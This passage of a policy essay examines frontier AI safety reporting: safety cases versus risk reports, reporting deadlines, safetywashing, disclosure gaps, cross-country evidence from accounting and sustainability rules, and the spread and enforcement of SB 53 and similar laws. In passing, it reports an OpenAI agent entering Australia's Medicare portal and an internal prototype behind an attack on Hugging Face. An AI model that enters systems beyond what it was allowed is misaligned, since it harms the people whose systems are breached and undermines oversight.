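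Greenblatt agrees that developers should bear the burden of proof. But he expects them to respond with bad safety cases, and doubts that a bad case would lead anyone to stop them. He suggests that developers should say when they can no longer argue convincingly that their models are safe, and that a risk report could include a safety case for others to criticise.

Buhl, Sett and colleagues are more optimistic in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024). They point out that a safety case makes a developer explain why its evidence is sufficient and under what conditions the argument holds. The developer has to show both that it followed its own framework and that doing so keeps the risk acceptable. This can expose assumptions that a list of test results would hide, such as the assumption that a model which fails a hacking test today will still fail once users have given it better tools.

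Other industries adopted safety cases after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Critics argued at the time that following design rules had not led companies to assess safety comprehensively. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is still little empirical evidence that safety cases work. Practitioners mostly consider them effective, but critics say they provide false assurance because a good one is very hard to write and review.

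The choice between the two may matter less than either side thinks. A commenter on Greenblatt's post on Redwood Research's blog doubted that calling a document a risk report would make its writers say more about extreme dangers. The missing survey answer that METR found behind Anthropic's February report supports that doubt, since Anthropic already called the document a risk report. Outside review seems to improve candour more than the name does.

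No one seems to have tested whether safety cases make staff less likely to look for danger. An experiment could give two teams the same test results, including several warning signs, then ask one team to write a safety case and the other a risk report, and compare how many of the signs each team mentions. The EU Code's Model Report partly combines the two approaches, because it has to cover both the case for safety and what would undermine it.

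### Reports tied to releases

SB 53's release-day deadline gives a developer a strong reason to finish its transparency report, and gives users the information when they are deciding whether to rely on the model.

The deadline may also lead to worse reports. Developers compete to release models quickly, and once the report is the last thing delaying a launch, managers will press staff to finish it. If a test gives a puzzling result three days before the launch, staff may describe it in one vague sentence instead of investigating. This is plausible, but there is no good evidence on how often it happens. A reader can't tell whether the writers of a thin report ran out of time or preferred to say little.

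Thorough outside review certainly takes longer than most launches allow. METR published its review of Anthropic's February report only in May.

Reports tied to releases also don't cover models used only internally, such as the OpenAI prototype behind the Hugging Face attack. Even a model planned for release may spend months in internal use before a report is due. If all the safety paperwork is due at launch, staff may start to think the danger begins only then.

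Developers could instead report at fixed intervals, such as every three months, and include internal models much more capable than the released ones. Staff could then investigate a strange result without delaying a product. A public version of California's confidential quarterly summaries could appear a few months late, so that developers wouldn't have to reveal their next product.

A model that enters use just after one report won't be covered until the next. Suppose the length of the tasks a developer's models can complete doubles every four months. It would grow by a factor of 2^(3/4), or about 1.7, between quarterly reports, and by 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, between half-yearly reports, the usual interval for updates under the EU Code. The developer's safeguards would have to be strong enough for models much more capable than those in its latest report, and faster progress would require more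 frequent reports.

Requiring a report before any internal use would close this gap, but staff would face the same time pressure earlier. A short report at release and a fuller one every quarter would probably be a better compromise.

### Safetywashing

A developer can also publish a great deal without being candid. *Safetywashing*, a term modeled on greenwashing, means using safety research, promises or reports to make a company seem safer than it is. A long system card may do this better than a short one, because readers can mistake length for care.

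Mid Sweden University's *Mandatory sustainability reporting* reports that the gap between how much companies disclosed and how well they performed widened at EU companies after the Non-Financial Reporting Directive. It calls this symbolic transparency. But the gap could also widen if companies honestly reported more about conduct that had stayed the same, so this doesn't prove that they misled anyone.

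Showing that an AI developer is safetywashing requires evidence that its conduct is worse than its reports suggest. The California Attorney General has made an allegation of this kind in a lawsuit against OpenAI, but no court has ruled on it.

### Three disclosure fallacies

A developer can also meet every legal requirement without telling outsiders what they need to know. Shen and colleagues identify three fallacies in laws on training-data transparency. Each fallacy leaves a gap between what a law promises and what it achieves. All three apply to safety reports, though not equally.

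The *specification gap* arises when a law doesn't require disclosure of the facts that would serve its purpose. AB 2013 makes developers state whether their training data includes copyrighted works, but it doesn't give a novelist a way to search the data for her own book. Safety reports under SB 53 have the same problem, since a developer may be able to comply without showing what its model can do with its safeguards removed.

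The *enforcement gap* arises when nobody makes sure that companies disclose what they should, and do so accurately. Shen and colleagues think American food labels are a warning, though advocates of AI transparency often cite them as a model. In random samples in 1994, the US Food and Drug Administration found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. Between 1998 and 2008, it obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels. AB 2013 doesn't name an agency to enforce it. Enforcement is stronger for safety reports, especially in the EU, where officials have more power to check them than in California.

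The *impact gap* remains when companies disclose accurate information but don't change in the way lawmakers hoped. Readers may not understand the information, or may have no better product to switch to. Companies may also respond unhelpfully. After American food companies had to label sesame as an allergen, more products listed it, because companies were less likely to be penalized for listing sesame unnecessarily than for omitting it. An AI developer could similarly list every conceivable risk so that nobody could accuse it of hiding one, which would leave readers unable to tell which risks its staff take seriously.

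This third gap is probably narrower for safety reports than for training data, because a few expert readers can sometimes get a quick response, as they did over Fable 5. Shen and colleagues recommend designing disclosures for journalists, academics and non-profits, who can explain them to everyone else.

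## Do the effects of reporting carry from one country to another?

Studies from the United States, Britain, the EU and China all suggest that companies become more careful when they have to report. The size of the effect varies a great deal, though, and a rule that works in one country may do little in another where nobody enforces it.

Someone who hopes that California's SB 53 will protect people in Australia could be relying on any of three claims:

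- If Australia passed the same law, it would have the same effect there.
- SB 53 makes developers more careful everywhere, because they build their models for the whole world.
- Other governments will copy SB 53.

The claim that reporting laws spread and the claim that they change developers' behavior need separate evidence. New York has largely copied California's SB 53, for example, but that doesn't show that either state's law makes developers more careful.

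Most of the research comes from the United States. Leuz and Wysocki (2015), in *The Economics of Disclosure and Financial Reporting Regulation*, found that researchers had studied every major American reform extensively and reforms elsewhere much less. They thought many American results might carry over because the basic trade-offs are probably similar in other countries, but good evidence of cause and effect was still rare.

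### Common accounting rules helped where enforcement changed

Accounting offers a good test of whether a rule has the same effect in different countries. In 2005 the EU began requiring listed companies to use International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS), a common set of accounting rules. Many other countries adopted them at around the same time.

Christensen, Hail and Leuz (2013), in *Mandatory IFRS Reporting and Changes in Enforcement*, asked whether the switch to IFRS made shares easier to trade. One of their measures was the gap between the prices at which investors can buy and sell a share. If an investor can buy at €10.10 and sell at €10.00, the gap is about 1%. Dealers tend to narrow the gap when they are less worried that the person they are trading with knows something they don't, so better accounts should narrow it too.

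The researchers also asked national regulators, accountants at PwC and academics when each country had substantially changed how it enforced accounting rules. Five European countries (Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the UK) had done so just as IFRS came in. For instance, some created a new supervisory agency or began checking companies' accounts proactively.

| Companies | New accounting rules? | New enforcement? | Were shares easier to trade? |
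|---|---|---|---|
| In the five countries | Yes | Yes | Yes, by 18% to 23% |
| In other EU countries | Yes | No | No clear change |
| Outside the EU, in countries with strong regulators | Yes | No | No clear change |
| In the five countries, but already using IFRS by choice | No | Yes | Yes |
| In Japan | No | Yes | Yes |

Companies that already used IFRS by choice had little to change in their accounts when IFRS became mandatory. Their shares still became easier to trade, but only in countries that changed enforcement. Shares also became easier to trade in Japan after it changed enforcement in 2005, even though it had not adopted IFRS. Enforcement therefore seems to have mattered much more than the new standards.

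The countries that changed enforcement may also have changed other things, such as how they regulated auditors. Christensen and colleagues could not rule out that enforcement helps only when good standards are already in place. Their results also concern what outsiders can see, since they measured how investors traded and not how carefully managers ran their companies.

Countries with good legal systems gained little from IFRS unless they also changed how they enforced accounting rules. If AI reporting works the same way, a government that copies SB 53 can't rely on competent courts and a competent civil service to make the law effective. It also has to give someone the job of reading the reports and the power to act on them.

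In 2016 the same three researchers published a study of two EU directives, one against insider dealing and market manipulation and the other on what listed companies must disclose. Member states adopted them at different times, so the researchers could compare countries that had adopted a directive with those that had not yet. Shares became easier to trade, but more so in countries that implemented the directives strictly and had a tradition of strict regulation. The common rules seem to have widened the gap between these countries and those with weaker regulation.

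The earlier calculation of when care pays helps explain this. A country that copies a rule about what reports must contain may make faults just as easy for a reader to find, but its own officials, courts and newspapers determine how likely a serious reader is and how much exposure costs. With the same invented figures for a clear report, care costs the developer $2 million. Skipping it costs an average of $6 million in a country where the chance of a serious reader is 0.3, but only $1 million where the chance is 0.05. The developer therefore takes care only in the first country, even though the two laws are identical.

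### Social and environmental reports in the EU and China

Research on social and environmental reporting comes closer to measuring carefulness. The EU's Non-Financial Reporting Directive was a fairly weak rule because companies could choose their own reporting standard and could skip a subject if they explained why, and each member state handled enforcement itself.

Even so, companies appear to have responded. *Real Effects of a Widespread CSR Reporting Mandate* (Fiechter, Hitz and Lehmann, 2022) found that companies increased their social and environmental activities, starting before the directive took effect. The increase came mainly from companies that had done and reported little before. *The effects of the EU non-financial reporting directive on corporate social responsibility* also found that more companies published reports and that their social and environmental performance improved.

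Ernst's *Corporate environmental performance under the NFRD* measured emissions, water use and waste from 2010 to 2021. On its main estimate, European companies cut their greenhouse gas emissions by about 22% compared with American companies that operated only in the United States. That is nearly three times the roughly 8% cut that Downar and colleagues found in Britain, where the rule was more specific and outsiders had verified the emissions data. It would be surprising if the vaguer European rule had worked so much better.

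There are other reasons to doubt the 22%. Energy, materials and utility companies, which emit the most, showed no significant fall in total emissions. At financial and health care companies, the fall came mainly from their suppliers' emissions, and where companies published no figures, the database used estimates. Ernst also ran the test on Japanese and Swiss companies as a check, and their emissions fell too. Ernst attributes that fall to policies those countries had adopted earlier, on the grounds that their companies' emissions were already following a different trend before 2016. That may be right, but it doesn't show how much European companies would have cut their emissions without the directive.

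China is a harder test, because campaigners and newspapers have less freedom there to put pressure on companies. In 2008 China required companies in two stock market indices to publish reports on their social responsibility, but did not require them to spend money on the environment. Chen, Hung and Wang (2018) compared these companies with others that did not have to report. Profitability fell at the reporting companies, and pollution fell in the cities where the rule affected the most companies.

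In those cities, industrial wastewater fell by 28% and sulphur dioxide emissions by 24% between 2006 and 2011, according to *CSR When Companies Pay and Society Benefits* (2019), a summary by HKUST, where Hung worked. It is unclear how much of this was due to reporting. China also had a national target to cut sulphur dioxide emissions by 10% between 2005 and 2010, so they would probably have fallen in many cities anyway.

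The most useful result for comparing countries is that the same rule affected state-owned and private companies differently within one country. State-owned companies accounted for most of the fall in profits, while private companies accounted for most of the fall in pollution. The researchers think managers of state-owned companies spent more, but less efficiently, because they were partly pursuing political benefits. HKUST reports that companies under greater government control put more money into staff protection and public relations.

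### Can one country's rule change a company everywhere?

A rule might make a company more careful worldwide even if no other country adopts it. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, calls this the *Brussels effect* when the rule comes from the EU. In her account, it depends on five conditions:

- The market is so large that companies don't want to leave it.
- Its officials have the expertise and the powers to enforce the rules.
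- Its rules are stricter than those elsewhere.
- The rules follow the customers, so a company can't escape them by moving its offices.
- Companies find it cheaper to follow one standard everywhere than to follow several.

Ernst looked for this effect in about 376 American companies with subsidiaries in the EU. After 2016, their greenhouse gas emissions fell by about 19% and their water use by about 13%, relative to companies that operated only in the United States. Their waste did not change significantly. The companies with European subsidiaries were much larger, and large multinationals had other reasons to cut emissions in those years, including pressure from investors. Ernst adjusted for size, but the results are only moderate evidence that the directive caused the change.

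Frontier AI meets some of Bradford's conditions. The EU is a large market, and its rules apply to companies that serve customers there, wherever those companies are based. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of nine laws and voluntary frameworks, also finds that the EU's rules cover more models, risks and types of harm than those of any American state. But developers can withhold a product from Europe. In 2024 Meta said it would not release a new model there, one that could handle images as well as text, because it found the EU's rules too unpredictable.

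The fifth condition affects carefulness and legibility differently. Training a separate frontier model for each region would cost far too much, so if the EU's AI Office persuades a developer to test a model more thoroughly, or to retrain it after a bad result, people in Brazil get the same improved model. A developer can more easily vary the filters around a model by country. The EU also has little leverage over an internal prototype that the developer never intends to sell in Europe.

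A developer can easily send a detailed Model Report to the AI Office and publish something much shorter for everyone else. In that case, the EU's rule could make the developer more careful worldwide while letting only a few officials in Brussels see more of what it does. By contrast, anyone in the world can read the public transparency reports that SB 53 requires, even if their own government has no similar law.

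### Do developers write one framework or several?

Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53. If one region's rules set the standard for the whole world, we would expect developers to write a single framework that satisfies the strictest rules. Anthropic's separate framework fits the idea that developers can easily write different documents for different regions.

OpenAI seems to have relied on one main document. Critics who accused it of breaking SB 53 quoted its Preparedness Framework, which it had already published for readers everywhere. But OpenAI and Anthropic published their first frameworks in 2023, before the EU adopted the AI Act. The EU largely asked for a kind of document these companies already had, so using one framework across countries is weak evidence of European influence.

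Meta and xAI provide another test, because neither fully accepted the EU's Code of Practice. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and objected to the rest, including the copyright rules.

So far, the Foundation Model Transparency Index does not show that developers that signed the Code have become more open relative to Meta, which did not sign. Meta's score fell sharply between the 2024 and 2025 editions, but so did the score of Mistral, which signed. This is a weak test of whether signing makes developers more open, because the index covers many subjects besides severe risks and the 2025 edition came out only months after the Code.

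xAI's record is no easier to interpret. It announced at the end of July 2025 that it would sign the safety chapter, and published Grok 4's overdue system card in August. The timing fits the Code, but it fits the public criticism from rival companies' researchers just as well.

### The Hiroshima reports

The G7's Hiroshima AI Process provides some evidence on whether developers think about EU law when they write for a wider audience. The G7 countries began the process in 2023, and it includes a voluntary code of conduct. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, then developed a questionnaire on how companies identify and manage risks, and published the first twenty sets of answers in April 2025.

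OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* lists the EU's AI Act and the OECD's own principles among the frameworks that guided how organisations classified risks. Hersey's (2025) *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?* notes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft were among the twenty reporting organisations. The Act's duties for general-purpose models did not apply until August 2025, so companies were referring to the Act before anyone could enforce those duties against them.

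"A hint" seems the right description, because a company can mention EU law in a questionnaire without changing any of its tests. The participants also volunteered, and some told the OECD that they saw reporting as preparation for regulation, so the twenty probably include more companies with an interest in EU law than a random sample would.

Several participants said that writing the report had clarified who was responsible for what and improved communication between technical, legal and executive teams. AI companies have given little other direct testimony that preparing a report can be useful internally. These are the companies' own accounts, though, and it is unclear whether better communication led to better safeguards.

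Participants in the Hiroshima scheme strongly objected to any ranking of the reports because they thought it would punish honesty and discourage companies from taking part. The backlash against Anthropic's frank system card suggests that this concern has some basis. But rankings may be what makes reporting effective. Companies in the greenhouse gas studies seem to have cut their emissions largely because they could see that they had fallen behind their rivals. The OECD acknowledges that the Hiroshima reports are sometimes hard to compare. A scheme that protects its participants from comparison may attract more reports but do less to change how companies behave.

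### What Chinese developers publish

Western reporting rules have had little visible influence on Chinese developers. The leading ones often publish detailed technical papers on how they built their models and release the models for download, but they publish much less about severe risks. Z.ai, then called Zhipu, promised at the Seoul summit to publish a safety framework. None of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored in 2025 came from a Chinese company, and no Chinese company was on the first list of signatories to the EU Code in August 2025.

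Chinese developers report to their own government. Since August 2023, companies whose public generative AI services could influence public opinion have had to carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms. The authorities publish lists of registered services but not the assessments, which deal largely with forbidden content. Outsiders therefore can't tell from the lack of a system card whether a Chinese developer has tested a model for dangerous capabilities. They can test a downloadable model themselves, but not the company's internal models.

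DeepSeek became more open for a different reason. It released its R1 model in January 2025 with little information about safety, but added details in response to reviewers before the scientific journal *Nature* published a paper on the model that September. The company wanted the prestige of publication, and the reviewers could ask for more information first. There is no sign that the review also changed the model.

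The EU could in principle reach Chinese developers more easily than California can. The AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Commission can also designate models trained with less. But a developer with few staff or customers in Europe has less reason to fear a European fine.

### How California's law spread

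The evidence that governments copy reporting rules is much stronger than the evidence that the rules' effects carry over. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie study of SB 53, says the law has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. That is broadly right, although New York's framework did not start from SB 53.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| September 2024 | California's governor vetoes SB 1047 and commissions a report on frontier AI policy |
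| June 2025 | New York's legislature passes the first version of the RAISE Act; the California report recommends more transparency |
| September 2025 | California's governor signs SB 53 |
| December 2025 | New York's governor signs the RAISE Act |
| March 2026 | New York amends the act to follow SB 53 closely |
| July 2026 | Illinois enacts SB 315, with the same definition of a critical safety incident |

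New York's legislature passed its own bill three months before California's SB 53 became law. SB 53 mainly influenced the amendment to New York's bill. Illinois then combined California's definition with New York's deadline for incident reports.

The yearly audit that Illinois added has spread less easily than other parts of these laws. According to CSIS, an early version of the RAISE Act required outside review, but opponents had it removed. California's legislators added a similar duty to SB 53 in July 2025 and took it out before the final vote. Only Illinois kept it, although a Michigan bill at an earlier stage also includes it. CSIS finds that the laws that passed were the modest ones, which mirrored what companies already did. Developers therefore partly influenced California's law, which in turn influenced the other states.

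A government that copies another's law also copies its faults. The California, New York and Illinois laws share the definition that left it unclear whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack. If California widens its definition, the other two states will keep the narrower one until their own legislatures act.

Comparing states that adopted the law at different times, as researchers did for fracking, would not work well for AI. A well is in one state, so drillers in a neighbouring state can serve as a comparison, but a developer releases the same model in every state. By the time New York's law takes effect in January 2027, SB 53 will have covered most of the same companies for a year. Researchers could detect a later law's effect only where it requires more than SB 53, and the Illinois audit is the clearest example.

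### Enforcement in December 2026

If enforcement matters as much for AI as it did for accounting, differences in governments' powers matter more than similarities in their laws. The table uses an imaginary developer with $20 billion in annual worldwide revenue.

| | Can officials demand evidence? | Can they stop a model? | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Yes, including access to the model | The Commission can order a recall | About $600 million |
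| California | Only in an investigation or lawsuit | Only by asking a court | $1 million per violation of SB 53 |
| New York and Illinois | Not under the new laws until 2027 | Not under the new laws until 2027 | None until 2027 |
| US federal government | Mainly through voluntary agreements | Partly, through export controls | None for failing to publish a safety report |

The EU has the strongest formal powers, but the Commission has held them for only four months, and developers don't yet know how readily it will use them.

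California has weaker powers but has used its courts more visibly, by suing OpenAI under laws older than SB 53. This suggests that a state's general powers can partly make up for a weak reporting law. Another government would gain less from copying SB 53 if it lacked comparable consumer law or a prosecutor willing to use it.

Countries without their own reporting law depend on what others pass on to them. Twelve weeks passed before Australia's government heard that an OpenAI agent had entered its Medicare portal. SB 53 sends incident reports to a California office but doesn't require that office to warn the country where the harm occurred. *Trust but Verify* predicts that many governments will want incident reports when a model causes serious harm within their borders.

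The federal government could undo the American state laws. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI legislation but dropped it. That December President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national law that would override them, as CSIS recounts. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself; that takes Congress or a court. In November, *Trust but Verify* still treated SB 53 as a working law.

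The administration has also become more concerned about dangerous models. CSIS dates the change to April 2026, when Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos because of the model's hacking abilities. An order in June set up a system through which companies can voluntarily give the government access to models before release. The same month, the government used export controls to block people who were not US citizens from accessing Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. That was a much stronger intervention than any reporting law had produced, and it reduced the leverage that European customers could give the EU over those models.

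If Congress did override the states, it could void California's law and the New York and Illinois laws copied from it all at once, so having three laws instead of one would make little difference. A national law might replace them with similar duties or weaker ones. If it required no public reports, Americans would have to rely on what developers published voluntarily or because foreign law required it.
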